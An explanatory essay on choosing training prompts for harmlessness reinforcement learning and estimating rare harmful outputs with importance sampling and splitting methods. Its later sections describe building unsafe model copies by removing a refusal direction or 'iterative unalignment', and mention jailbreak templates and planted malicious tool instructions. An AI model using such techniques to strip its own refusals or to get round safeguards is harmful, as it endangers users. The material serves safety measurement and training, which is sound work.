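# Choosing prompts for harmlessness training when harmful behavior is rare

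## Harmlessness training and the two ways harm can be rare

Harmlessness training makes a language model less likely to give harmful responses, such as instructions for making a weapon or encouragement to someone thinking of suicide. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a large corpus. Developers mostly use two methods, often one after the other. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers to a set of prompts, an automatic grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more probable.

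In reinforcement learning, the developer chooses the prompts and the grader but does not write the answers, so training can correct a bad answer only if the prompts elicit it or something close to it. Common bad answers are easy to elicit. But if a bad answer appears once in a hundred thousand responses, a developer who trains on a random sample of ordinary prompts will hardly ever see it. The usual remedy is to train on riskier prompts than people normally send. Deciding how much riskier they should be, and weighing the drawbacks, is largely a sampling problem, and statisticians have spent decades studying how to sample rare events.

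### One step of training

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the basic loop. The developer draws a prompt from the training set. The policy (the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt) generates a response, and a reward model, usually another language model that outputs a number, scores it. The optimizer then uses the score to adjust the policy's weights slightly, and the loop repeats with fresh prompts, often for thousands or millions of batches. Researchers call each sampled response a rollout. Many current algorithms sample several rollouts per prompt and compare them to see which did better than usual for that prompt.

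In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, an open recipe from Carnegie Mellon University, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 2,000 prompts, with eight rollouts on each, and went through the whole set three times. On harmful prompts, a moderation tool rated each answer from 0 to 1 in categories such as harassment and violence. If every rating was below 0.1, the answer earned the full reward of 1; otherwise it earned 1 minus the highest rating. On harmless prompts, a different reward model scored how well the answer did the task. The team included harmless prompts because, in early runs on harmful prompts alone, the model's answers got shorter and it also began to refuse harmless requests, a fault known as over-refusal.

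The formula behind the weight adjustment is the policy gradient. In the version that Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, take as their starting point, with the symbols changed slightly, the update follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,(r(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

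Here $x$ is a prompt, $q$ gives how often the developer draws each prompt, $y$ is a rollout from the policy $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, and $r$ is the reward. The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make $y$ more probable. $(r-b)$ sets how far to move and whether to move along that direction or against it. The baseline $b$ is typically the average reward of the other rollouts on the same prompt, so a rollout becomes more probable if its reward is above that average and less probable if it is below.

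Suppose that, of eight rollouts on one risky prompt, seven refuse and score 1 while one complies and scores 0. For the harmful rollout, the other seven average 1, so the bracket is 0 − 1 = −1 and the update strongly lowers the probability of that response. For each refusal, the other seven average 6/7, so the bracket is 1 − 6/7 = 1/7 and the update slightly raises the probability of the refusal. If all eight had refused, every bracket would have been zero, and the reward on this prompt would not have changed the weights.

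Many recipes also subtract a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the policy's response probabilities move away from those of the starting model, and it helps keep the policy's answers fluent and varied. Kim and colleagues kept a small KL penalty. Lambert notes that many recipes for reasoning models now omit it.

### Where the prompts come from

The policy gradient contains the training distribution $q$, which is how often each prompt comes up in training, but not the deployment distribution $d(x)$, which is how often each prompt $x$ comes up in real use. Developers could make the two equal by training on a random sample of user traffic, but in harmlessness training they generally don't.

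The older recipes already used prompts collected for the purpose, but they differed most in the source of the score. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used human judgments and updated both the reward models and the policies about once a week with new feedback. Its *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced the human labels for harmful outputs with a model's comparisons of responses under a written list of principles. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and assigned each general query to either a safety set or a helpfulness set, each with its own reward. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), on an open model from Nvidia, describes a reward model trained on pairs of answers, one better than the other. On harmful prompts, the better answer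 was safe and the worse one unsafe. The developers obtained the unsafe answers partly with jailbreak templates (wordings that get a model past its safeguards). On safe prompts, the worse answer was a needless refusal.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) gives a more recent and fuller account of the prompts. Beam is the company Reflection's first open-weight model and has 501 billion parameters. Reflection trained a separate copy of the model for safety and alignment, then merged it with a copy trained for coding and reasoning. In the safety copy's RL run, safety prompts had a fixed weight of 5% in the mixture. Within that 5%, Reflection used five harmful prompts for every harmless one. Most were single requests. The rest were longer conversations with at least one harmful turn, jailbreaks, and tasks in which the model uses software tools and meets a planted malicious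 instruction or an opportunity for a dangerous action. Reflection generated some prompts with its own synthetic pipeline and got others from outside vendors and from human red-teamers, who look for ways to make a model misbehave.

The grader in this run gave each response a pass or a fail. On harmless requests, it passed answers and failed refusals. On harmful requests, it failed answers and passed both refusals and responses that steered the user towards something safer. For jailbreaks, the grader was given the plain request behind the disguise.

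Reflection also dropped every task that the model already handled reliably after supervised fine-tuning, so that training would focus on the cases it still got wrong. The training prompts therefore differed from ordinary traffic both in containing far more risky kinds of prompt than users would plausibly send and in including, within each kind, only prompts on which the current model still failed. Over the RL stage, the safety copy's refusals of harmful requests rose by a relative 8.3%, while its compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5%. The later merging step undid about half of the first change and most of the second. These figures compare the model before and after the entire stage, so they cannot isolate the effect of the five-to-one ratio, but they do suggest that a poorly chosen mixture could make a model worse.

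A mixture can also leave out a whole kind of use. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all the harmlessness training environments for Anthropic's Claude 4 models were chats without tool calls.

### A rare prompt, or a rare response

Designing a training distribution requires a measure of how dangerous each prompt is. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a prompt's elicitation probability, $p(x)$, which is the chance that a single rollout on it shows the harmful behavior. Although each rollout either shows the behavior or doesn't, $p(x)$ is continuous, and they found that it is small but nonzero for many prompts. Even a jailbreak attempt that the model nearly always refuses will sometimes succeed if one samples it often enough.

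The deployment harm rate, the share of responses in real use that are harmful, then follows from the two quantities:

$$H=\sum_x d(x)\,p(x).$$

A prompt's contribution to the overall rate of harm is its frequency multiplied by its elicitation probability, so it can be small because either factor is small. Some prompts are rare but often cause harm. Others almost never cause harm but are so common that their occasional failures add up. A simple example has two classes of prompt. Class A is ordinary traffic, which makes up 99.9% of all prompts, and each prompt in it has an elicitation probability of one in a million. Class B makes up the remaining 0.1%, and each of its prompts has an elicitation probability of 1%.

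| | Share of traffic, $d$ | Elicitation probability, $p$ | Harmful responses per 100,000 in use | Share of all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 99.9% | 0.0001% | 0.1 | 9% |
| Class B | 0.1% | 1% | 1.0 | 91% |
| Both | 100% | | 1.1 | 100% |

The harm rate is about 1.1 per 100,000 responses, and class B, a thousandth of the traffic, causes about 91% of it.

The example's numbers are invented, but they are not far from OpenAI's measurements. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues ran automated graders over ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed their data to be used this way. For every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, they counted 3.7 with disallowed self-harm content, 4.6 with extremist content and 110.2 with disallowed sexual content. The example's overall rate is a little below the lowest of these rates.

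Prompts like those in class B exist too. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If GPT-5.4's 3.7 self-harm failures per 100,000 messages had all come in reply to the 50 that show suicidal thinking, the average elicitation probability of those 50 would be about 7%. This is a very rough ceiling, because the two counts come from different months and use different definitions, and some of the failures must have come from other prompts. An average of around 1% is still possible.

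Class A causes little of the harm, but it still matters for a large service that handles a great many prompts. At a billion responses a day (Jones and colleagues speak of billions of queries daily), the example gives about 10,000 harmful responses from class B and about 1,000 from class A. A developer who fixed class B completely would still have the 1,000. Jones and colleagues define aggregate risk as the chance that at least one of $n$ responses is harmful. They point out that this risk can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous, because low probabilities compound over many prompts.

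The line between the classes is also less clear in practice than in the table. Suppose a developer knows only that ordinary traffic fails once in a million responses. That average could mean that every prompt carries the same risk, as the example assumes, or that one prompt in ten thousand carries a 1% risk and the rest carry none. In the second case, the traffic contains hidden class B prompts, which the developer could in principle find and train on.

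### Why ordinary traffic seldom corrects the behavior

Suppose a developer trained on ordinary traffic, so that $q=d$. A run the size of Kim and colleagues' has 48,000 rollouts (2,000 prompts, eight rollouts per prompt, three passes). About two of the prompts would belong to class B. The developer should expect about 0.5 harmful responses over the whole run, so the run might well contain none.

Zhao and colleagues explain that a low-reward response loses probability directly only when the policy samples it, so a batch with no harmful responses does not directly make any harmful response less likely. A response that isn't sampled can still lose probability in two indirect ways. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to one, so when an update raises some of them, others must fall. A penalty on one response may also spread to similar ones through generalization. Neither effect is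 negligible, and the second may be large, since a model that learns to refuse one request for a weapon will probably refuse many others. But the developer does not control which responses the indirect effects reach, and a batch of ordinary prompts with ordinary good answers may contain nothing that resembles the harmful response.

Doubling the computing power only doubles the number of harmful responses found. Reflection's entire RL campaign for Beam generated over 100 million rollouts. That many rollouts on the example's ordinary traffic would produce about 1,100 harmful responses, about 1,000 of them from class B.

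The supply of harmful responses also shrinks as training works. Zhao and colleagues point out that the less often the policy gives a bad response, the fewer direct corrections that response receives. At the start of the example, ordinary traffic yields about one harmful response per 91,000 rollouts. Once training has cut class B's elicitation probability from 1% to 0.1%, it yields about one per 500,000, assuming class A has not changed. By then the two classes cause equal amounts of harm.

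Oversampling means drawing a kind of prompt more often in training than it occurs in deployment, and it works very well for class B. One rollout in a hundred on class B prompts is harmful at the start, so if all 48,000 rollouts used class B prompts, about 480 would be harmful, compared with an expected half of one under ordinary traffic. A developer doesn't need to train only on class B, however. If class B replaced the harmful prompts in a mixture like Beam's, it would make up about 4% of the draws (five sixths of 5%), roughly 40 times its share of traffic, and about one rollout in 2,400 would be harmful.

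The same method does not help with class A. Class A already makes up nearly all of the traffic, and on any of its prompts the policy produces an average of one harmful rollout per million. A filter like Reflection's would discard these prompts, since the model handles them reliably by any practical test. To see class A's failures more often, a developer has to change how the model samples responses or find the hidden prompts on which failures concentrate, if there are any.

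Even for class B, the choice is harder than in the example. A developer doesn't know the elicitation probabilities of real prompts in advance, and must use rollouts or guesswork to find out which prompts are dangerous. These probabilities also change as the policy changes. Rollouts on risky prompts leave fewer for ordinary requests, which the model must continue to answer well. The developer therefore has to decide which prompts to draw, and how often, with a fixed number of rollouts.

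## Importance sampling and related methods for rare events

The choice of prompts is easiest to analyse when the model is finished and the developer only wants to estimate its deployment harm rate, $H$. A good choice then gives an accurate estimate from few rollouts.

The simplest approach, Monte Carlo sampling, is to draw $N$ prompts from real traffic, sample one rollout on each and report the harmful share. The relative error is the standard deviation of this estimate divided by the true value. To keep it below $\epsilon$, as Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, one needs

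$$N>\frac{1-H}{H\,\epsilon^2}.$$

In the running example, $H$ is about 1.1 per 100,000, so estimating it with a 10% error takes about 9.1 million rollouts, of which about 100 would be harmful. Roughly 100 harmful responses give a 10% error at any low rate, but the developer has to sample more responses to collect them as harm gets rarer. At a rate of one in a billion, that takes about $10^{11}$ rollouts.

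### Correcting for a different choice of prompts

Importance sampling draws prompts from a proposal distribution $q$ and then corrects for having done so. Let $h(x,y)$ be 1 if $y$ is a harmful response to $x$ and 0 otherwise. The developer draws prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$ from $q$, samples one rollout $y_i$ on each, and computes

$$\hat H=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{d(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i,y_i).$$

The ratio $d(x)/q(x)$ is the importance weight. If class B makes up about 4% of the draws but only 0.1% of traffic, each harmful response from class B gets a weight of about 1/40.

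A rollout on prompt $x$ is harmful with probability $p(x)$, so the expected value of the estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat H]=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{d(x)}{q(x)}\,p(x)=\sum_x d(x)\,p(x)=H.$$

The proposal cancels, which makes the estimator unbiased. This holds for every $q$ that gives some probability to each prompt that contributes to the harm rate. The proposal does affect the variance. On prompt $x$ the weighted result is $d(x)/q(x)$ with probability $p(x)$ and zero otherwise, so its mean square is $(d(x)/q(x))^2p(x)$. Averaging over draws from $q$ and subtracting the squared mean gives

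$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat H)=\frac1N\left[\sum_x\frac{d(x)^2p(x)}{q(x)}-H^2\right].$$

Setting $q=d$ turns this into $(H-H^2)/N$, the variance of ordinary sampling. A better proposal has to make the sum smaller. Computing the weights also requires $d(x)$. A developer can measure the share of traffic that each broad class of prompt receives, but $d(x)$ is usually unknown for individual prompts.

### Two different best proposals

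Suppose the developer could choose responses as well as prompts, and so could sample pairs from any distribution $q(x,y)$. The weight would then be $d(x)\pi(y\mid x)/q(x,y)$, where $\pi$ is the policy. The best proposal is the true distribution restricted to harmful cases:

$$q^*(x,y)=\frac{d(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)\,h(x,y)}{H}.$$

Every draw from $q^*$ is harmful and has weight $H$, so a single sample would estimate $H$ correctly with zero variance. Nobody can use this proposal directly, because it contains the unknown $H$ and requires knowing in advance which responses are harmful, but it serves as a target for methods that shape the responses.

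A developer who can choose only the prompts must take whatever the policy answers. The task is then to minimise the sum in the variance formula over all $q$ that add up to one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\Big(\sum_x d(x)\sqrt{p(x)}\Big)^2\le\Big(\sum_x\frac{d(x)^2p(x)}{q(x)}\Big)\Big(\sum_x q(x)\Big)=\sum_x\frac{d(x)^2p(x)}{q(x)},$$

and the two sides are equal exactly when $q(x)$ is proportional to $d(x)\sqrt{p(x)}$. This is the best prompt proposal.

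In the running example, the two proposals divide their draws between the classes in almost opposite ways. The ideal proposal over pairs takes 91% of its draws from class B, matching that class's share of the harm. The best prompt proposal takes only 9% from class B and 91% from class A. The policy gives a harmful response to a class A prompt only one time in a million, so a developer who controls only the prompts has to draw a great many of them to learn anything about that class. If every class A draw produced a harmful response, a few draws would be enough.

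Drawing each prompt in proportion to the harm it causes, $d(x)p(x)$, is no more efficient than ordinary sampling. Substituting it into the variance formula gives the same variance, $(H-H^2)/N$. The optimum uses the square root of the elicitation probability, so it lies between ignoring that probability, as ordinary sampling does, and using it in full.

### Why too much oversampling is worse than none

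The table gives the number of rollouts the example needs for a 10% relative error, by the share of the sample that comes from class B.

| Share of draws from class B | Rollouts needed | Part due to scarcity | Part due to unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (ordinary traffic) | 9.1 million | 9.1 million | 0 |
| 4% (a mixture like Beam's) | 1.1 million | 240,000 | 0.8 million |
| 9% (best prompt proposal) | 1.0 million | 110,000 | 0.9 million |
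| 50% | 1.7 million | 20,000 | 1.6 million |
| 90% | 8.3 million | 11,000 | 8.2 million |
| 99% | 82.5 million | 10,000 | 82.5 million |

The last two columns use a formula that Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) derive in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. If $r$ is the share of draws from the proposal that are harmful, the squared relative error is

$$\frac1N\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

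The first term measures how seldom the proposal produces the event. In the second, $\chi^2$ measures how much the mix of harmful cases under the proposal differs from the mix in real use. $\chi^2$ is zero if the proposal makes every harmful case more frequent by the same factor. Oversampling class B rapidly shrinks the first term, but it also almost eliminates harmful class A responses from the sample, which increases the second term.

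Class A causes 9% of the harm, so estimating the total harm to within 10% requires some evidence about class A. Getting that evidence takes at least 825,000 rollouts on class A, whatever else the sample contains. If class A is 1% of the draws, the developer needs 82.5 million draws to get that many rollouts.

The optimum is fairly flat, though. A mixture with 4% from class B needs only about 6% more rollouts than the best one, so a developer who somewhat misjudges the elicitation probabilities will lose little efficiency. The losses become serious when the mixture overshoots the optimum by a wide margin.

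Too much oversampling also gives misleading results. If the developer takes 99% of a million draws from class B, about 9,900 of those responses will be harmful. The 10,000 draws from class A have a 1% chance of producing a single harmful response, which would carry a weight of about 100. In 99 runs out of 100, the estimate is about 1.0 per 100,000, which is 9% too low, although the spread within the sample suggests an error of only 1%. In the remaining run, the harmful response from class A raises the estimate to ten times the true rate. Averaging the estimates over many runs would give the correct rate, but the developer will do only one run.

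### Missing support and effective sample size

A developer who drops class A needs far fewer rollouts. Class B's elicitation probability is 1%, and measuring that to within 10% takes about 9,900 rollouts. Multiplying by class B's share of traffic gives its contribution, 1.0 per 100,000. This measures class B well, but the result would be the same if class A contributed 0.1 per 100,000, or 10. As an estimate of the total, it has missing support, meaning that the proposal gives no probability to some prompts that contribute to the total. More sampling makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct for the missing prompts.

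When a few samples have such large weights that they dominate the estimate, statisticians speak of weight degeneracy. A common check is the effective sample size,

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of sample $i$. It equals the number of samples if all the weights are equal and falls towards 1 if one weight dominates. In the run with 99% from class B, it is about 1% of the number of draws, which is a clear warning.

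The check works less well on the harmful responses alone. In 99 of 100 such runs, all 9,900 harmful responses come from class B and have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 9,900, the maximum possible, even though the estimate has missed class A. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that the measured value can stay high while harmful cases missing from the sample make the true mismatch arbitrarily large.

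Degeneracy is harder to avoid when the proposal changes the responses, because a response's weight is the product of the probability ratios of its tokens. If a response has 100 tokens, and each is 10% more probable under the original model than under the proposal, its weight is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800.

One way to protect against a poor proposal is to include the original distribution in it. Corso and colleagues call this defensive importance sampling and note that it limits the worst-case variance. If half of the prompts come from ordinary traffic and the weights use the combined distribution, no weight can exceed 2. The developer then needs at most about twice as many rollouts as with ordinary sampling, however bad the other half of the proposal is. In the example, splitting the draws evenly between ordinary traffic and class B takes about 1.7 million rollouts, which is more than the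 best proposal would need but one fifth of what ordinary sampling needs.

### Finding a proposal, or doing without one

Both best proposals depend on elicitation probabilities that the developer doesn't know. The cross-entropy method learns a proposal from samples. It requires a severity score, such as a moderation tool's rating, and treats a case as harmful if the score passes some threshold. Corso and colleagues give the steps of each round:

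1. Draw a batch from the current proposal and compute the importance weights.
2. Sort the batch by severity.
3. Set a temporary threshold so that a fixed fraction of the batch, say the worst tenth, passes it. Never set it higher than the real threshold.
4. Refit the proposal to make the passing cases more probable, counting each by its importance weight.

The temporary threshold rises each round until it reaches the real one. The final estimate can use all the weighted samples.

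Step 4 brings the proposal closer in KL divergence to the ideal distribution over pairs, but it does not minimise the variance. This matters for a developer who can choose only prompts, because the closest such a proposal can get to the ideal is to draw each prompt in proportion to $d(x)p(x)$, which gains nothing over sampling from $d(x)$. It would be better to use the samples to estimate $p(x)$ and then draw prompts in proportion to $d(x)\sqrt{p(x)}$. A learned proposal may also concentrate on one type of failure and miss the others. For this reason, Corso and colleagues trained several proposals together when they extended the method to sequences of actions and tested it on a controller that balances a pendulum.

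Splitting methods avoid weights by reaching the rare event through a series of less rare ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a version called subset simulation:

1. Draw 1,000 cases from the original distribution and score them.
2. Set the first threshold so that the worst 100 pass. The chance of passing it is then about 0.1.
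3. Make small random changes to those 100 cases, over and over. Accept or reject each change by a rule that preserves the original probabilities, and reject any that falls below the threshold. After 900 new cases, there are 1,000 that approximate the original distribution above the threshold.
4. Raise the threshold so that the worst 100 of these pass, and repeat until the real threshold is within reach.
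5. Multiply the fractions together.

One of their runs used three thresholds, each with a pass rate of 0.1, and a final stage in which about a third of the cases showed the behavior. Multiplying these rates gave a probability of 0.034%. The run took 3,700 model calls, in which ordinary sampling would have produced about one example of the behavior.

Splitting needs a score that rises gradually. If a response either contains the dangerous instructions or doesn't, there is no intermediate threshold to set. Splitting also fails if small changes to the cases already found cannot lead to other cases that matter.

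### Rare outputs over many prompts

Most research on rare outputs of language models varies either the prompts or the responses, but not both.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) varied the prompts and made the model deterministic. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and built prompts by drawing each token independently, for example from tokens common in English text or Python code. The rare event was the model's top prediction being a particular target token. They used $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) samples to find target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, then gave each estimation method about 65,000 model calls.

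Two of their methods used importance sampling. One raised the probability of individual prompt tokens that the model's gradients linked to the target. The other changed a prompt one token at a time in a random walk, so it could exploit combinations of tokens. Two further methods fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations or its output scores and extrapolated into the tail, without looking for prompts that produced the target. The better of these split each activation vector into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and recombined them into billions of artificial samples.

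Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a loss that is about 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. On the four-layer model, the two importance sampling methods had the lowest average losses, 1.48 for the random walk and 1.92 for the token-by-token method, but their errors were still large. The better extrapolation method had an average loss of 2.16, and the best constant guess 2.62. Wu and Hilton calculated these losses after fitting a correction to each method's outputs, because many raw estimates were zero.

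Importance sampling also has to find examples of the rare behavior, a limitation that no tuning can remove. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but it is easy to estimate how often that hash occurs by treating the outputs as random. Extrapolation could succeed in such cases, though in their tests the false assumption of independence limited its performance even with many more samples. All four methods need access to the model's internals or its output scores, and the two that use importance sampling also need gradients.

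Eshra and colleagues' method needs only prompts and responses, which let them test commercial models. Subset simulation requires prompts that can change in small steps, so they drew a vector of 200 random numbers and mapped it to a string of 40 tokens using a small open model's vocabulary. They measured how often a model's response reached 20,000 tokens or, for the open-weight models, became repetitive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort reached 20,000 tokens on about 0.03% of these prompts, and GPT-5.4 at its highest setting did so on 1.3%.

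Such prompts are very unlike ordinary traffic, and the result depends heavily on how they are built. Changing the small model that supplied the vocabulary changed some estimates by up to a hundredfold. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their estimates as a common basis for comparing models, not as rates in use. They checked the method against ordinary sampling in four configurations and do not claim that it is accurate for much lower probabilities. Ties in the score, such as many responses of equal length, can bias the estimate. The behaviors studied were wasteful output, not harmful content, so the study does not establish whether a safety grader's scores would rise smoothly enough for the method to work.

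### Rare responses to a single prompt

The other line of work fixes the prompt and estimates its elicitation probability. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed that checking a single answer per request can miss harmful behavior. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always generated its most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

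To avoid sampling 10,000 answers each time, they made an unsafe copy of the model as the proposal. They found a direction in the model's activations that is associated with refusal and partly removed it. The copy had three settings: how much of the direction to remove, how far to blend the copy's predictions with the original's, and after how many tokens to hand the response back to the original model. The last setting keeps the importance weights from becoming too extreme, because every token after the handover contributes a ratio of one. They chose the settings with the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests and used the same copy for every request.

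The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around one in ten thousand. The evidence is weakest for the rarest responses because the reference values came from 10,000 samples, which contain about one harmful answer at that rate, and the comparison left out requests whose reference value was zero. The method requires the model's weights, and the automatic judge's mistakes carry over into the estimates. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single-turn requests to models without extended reasoning.

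They also used the method to show how strongly the elicitation probability depends on wording. Another model rewrote each request in 25 ways, without trying to make it a jailbreak. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was $5\times10^{-12}$ in the original wording and 0.15% in the worst rewrite. The first figure is far too small to check against any reference sample, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the worst rewrites produced harmful answers after far fewer samples. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer within 100 samples to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewrites. An estimate of $p(x)$ for one wording may therefore not hold for another.

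Yang and colleagues reached much lower probabilities by training the proposal. Their method, iterative unalignment, adjusts the weights of a copy of the model to raise a surrogate score, a smooth quantity that tends to be higher when the event occurs. Training on this score requires no examples of the event. A KL penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and the method strengthens the penalty when the effective sample size falls below a target. If the event is an agent gaining elevated permissions and then deleting data, the surrogate might reward the delete command. It can also reward some harmless cases, since these only waste samples. But if it fails to reward some harmful cases, the copy may never produce them, and the penalty cannot restore them.

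The team chose 319 events whose probabilities they could establish independently. Most were the appearance of a particular token somewhere in the output. Adding up the model's next-token probabilities for that token along ordinary rollouts gives an accurate reference value, even if the token never appears. For events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$ in 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small, the method needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten in 95% of attempts, while ordinary sampling needed 92 million. Each proposal also took 38,400 rollouts to train, and the gain was about 950-fold with those included.

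The gain shrinks for events that are more common or more complex. When the event was three given words in a given order, the method took about 35 times less total computation than ordinary sampling at a probability of about one in a million, but more than twice as much at one in ten thousand. When the words could come in any order, the best overall gain was 11-fold. For equally rare events, the method also needed about four times as many samples on Gemma-2, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, as on GPT-2 Small. A harmful answer can take many more forms than three words in any order, so the largest gains probably would not carry over to harmfulness, though no one has a reference value precise enough to test this.

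*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to partly written responses. The method starts many responses with equal weights and has the original model write a few tokens of each. It sorts the partial responses into groups, copies some and drops others so that each group has about the same number, and shares each group's total weight among its members. After several rounds, it adds up the weights of the harmful finished responses to estimate the probability of a harmful response. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, because copying and dropping responses preserves each group's total weight and the original model writes every token.

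The method's efficiency depends on how responses are grouped. On a toxic-story task with a small model and a probability of about $1.2\times10^{-5}$, the best version was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. It grouped responses first by the model's internal representations and later by toxicity score. Grouping by toxicity score throughout was less than half as efficient as ordinary sampling, presumably because the first few words of a story reveal little about how it will end. Even the best version's estimates varied by more than their average. The reference probability came from about a million samples, which included only some 13 toxic stories, so it is itself uncertain by more than a quarter. The small differences in accuracy that Liu and colleagues report between methods on this task therefore mean little.

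The method does have an advantage when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story after sampling and reused the same responses. The estimate from a steered copy like Angell and colleagues' was off by 58%, because the copy rarely produced the newly included stories. The best weighted-ensemble estimates stayed within about 2%. The best way to group responses requires access to the model's internal representations. Grouping them by score doesn't, but a developer must still be able to resume a response from any point.

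To estimate the deployment harm rate, a developer needs these estimates for many prompts. If class A's risk is concentrated in one prompt in 10,000, the developer would have to test about 10,000 prompts to expect to find one dangerous prompt. At 500 samples each, as with the steered copies, that is 5 million rollouts, more than half of what ordinary sampling needs for the whole estimate. Training a separate proposal for each prompt, as in iterative unalignment, would take 384 million rollouts. It would probably take less compute to draw a large number of ordinary prompts and sample one response to each from a single shared unsafe copy, using the weights to correct for sampling from the copy. Angell and colleagues describe estimates over a realistic distribution of safe prompts as a valuable extension, but their own experiments cover only small, fixed sets of requests.

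## What a model is trained to do when harmful prompts are oversampled

A developer who measures the harm rate on oversampled prompts has to apply importance weights, or the estimate will be wrong. In training, the weights are optional. They keep the objective the same despite the different selection of prompts, but the developer may prefer the objective that results from leaving them out.

### The gradient with and without weights

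Let $R_\theta(x)$ be the average reward of the policy's responses to prompt $x$. The deployment objective averages this over real traffic:

$$J_d(\theta)=\sum_x d(x)\,R_\theta(x).$$

Suppose the developer draws prompts from $q$ and multiplies each rollout's update by the importance weight $d(x)/q(x)$. The expected update is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{d(x)}{q(x)}\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{d(x)}{q(x)}\,\nabla_\theta R_\theta(x)=\nabla_\theta J_d(\theta).$$

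The training distribution cancels, as it did in the estimate of the harm rate, so the choice of $q$ affects the noise in the updates but not their average direction.

The standard policy gradient has no importance weights. Its expected value is the gradient of

$$J_q(\theta)=\sum_x q(x)\,R_\theta(x)=\sum_x d(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{d(x)}\,R_\theta(x).$$

The second form is the deployment objective with the reward on each prompt multiplied by $q(x)/d(x)$. In the running example, class B makes up 0.1% of traffic. If the developer draws half of the training prompts from each class, the multiplier is 500 for class B and about 0.5 for class A. An error on class B therefore counts 999 times as much as an error on class A. In a mixture like Beam's, with about 4% from class B, it counts a little over 40 times as much.

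In a run of 48,000 rollouts, half use class B prompts, and about 240 of those responses are harmful. With importance weights, each harmful response counts as 0.002 of a response, so together they count as 0.48. A run of the same size on ordinary traffic would also average 0.48 harmful class B responses, but it would usually contain one or none. Weighted oversampling produces the same average push against these responses, but the push varies less between runs because it is spread over about 240 small corrections. Without the weights, each correction counts in full, and the push is 500 times stronger.

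So the weights remove much of what a developer usually wants from oversampling. Oversampling with these weights estimates the correction more accurately, but the correction is still very weak, and it stays weak if the run is short.

### Oversampling as a statement about severity

A developer who thinks errors on class B are especially serious could scale up the class B rewards instead. Multiplying them all by 999 and applying the importance weights gives the same expected gradient as the unweighted half-and-half mixture, except that it is about twice as large. The two approaches are not interchangeable in practice, however.

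Oversampling a prompt gives more weight to every error on it, including needless refusals. If a developer samples questions about medicine doses more often, dangerous and unhelpful answers both get more weight in training, but their relative weight stays the same. A reward, by contrast, can heavily penalize the dangerous answers alone.

The severity implied by a mixture also depends on the makeup of traffic, which the developer may not have measured well. If class B were really 0.01% of traffic, the same half-and-half mixture would count its errors 9,999 times as much as class A's, even if nobody had chosen that weighting. A penalty written into the reward is easier to examine and dispute than one implied by the mixture.

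Some algorithms cancel the effect of scaling rewards by severity. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, usually divides each rollout's advantage over the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Multiplying all the rewards on a prompt by 999 also multiplies that standard deviation by 999, so the update does not change, whereas drawing the prompt more often still has its full effect.

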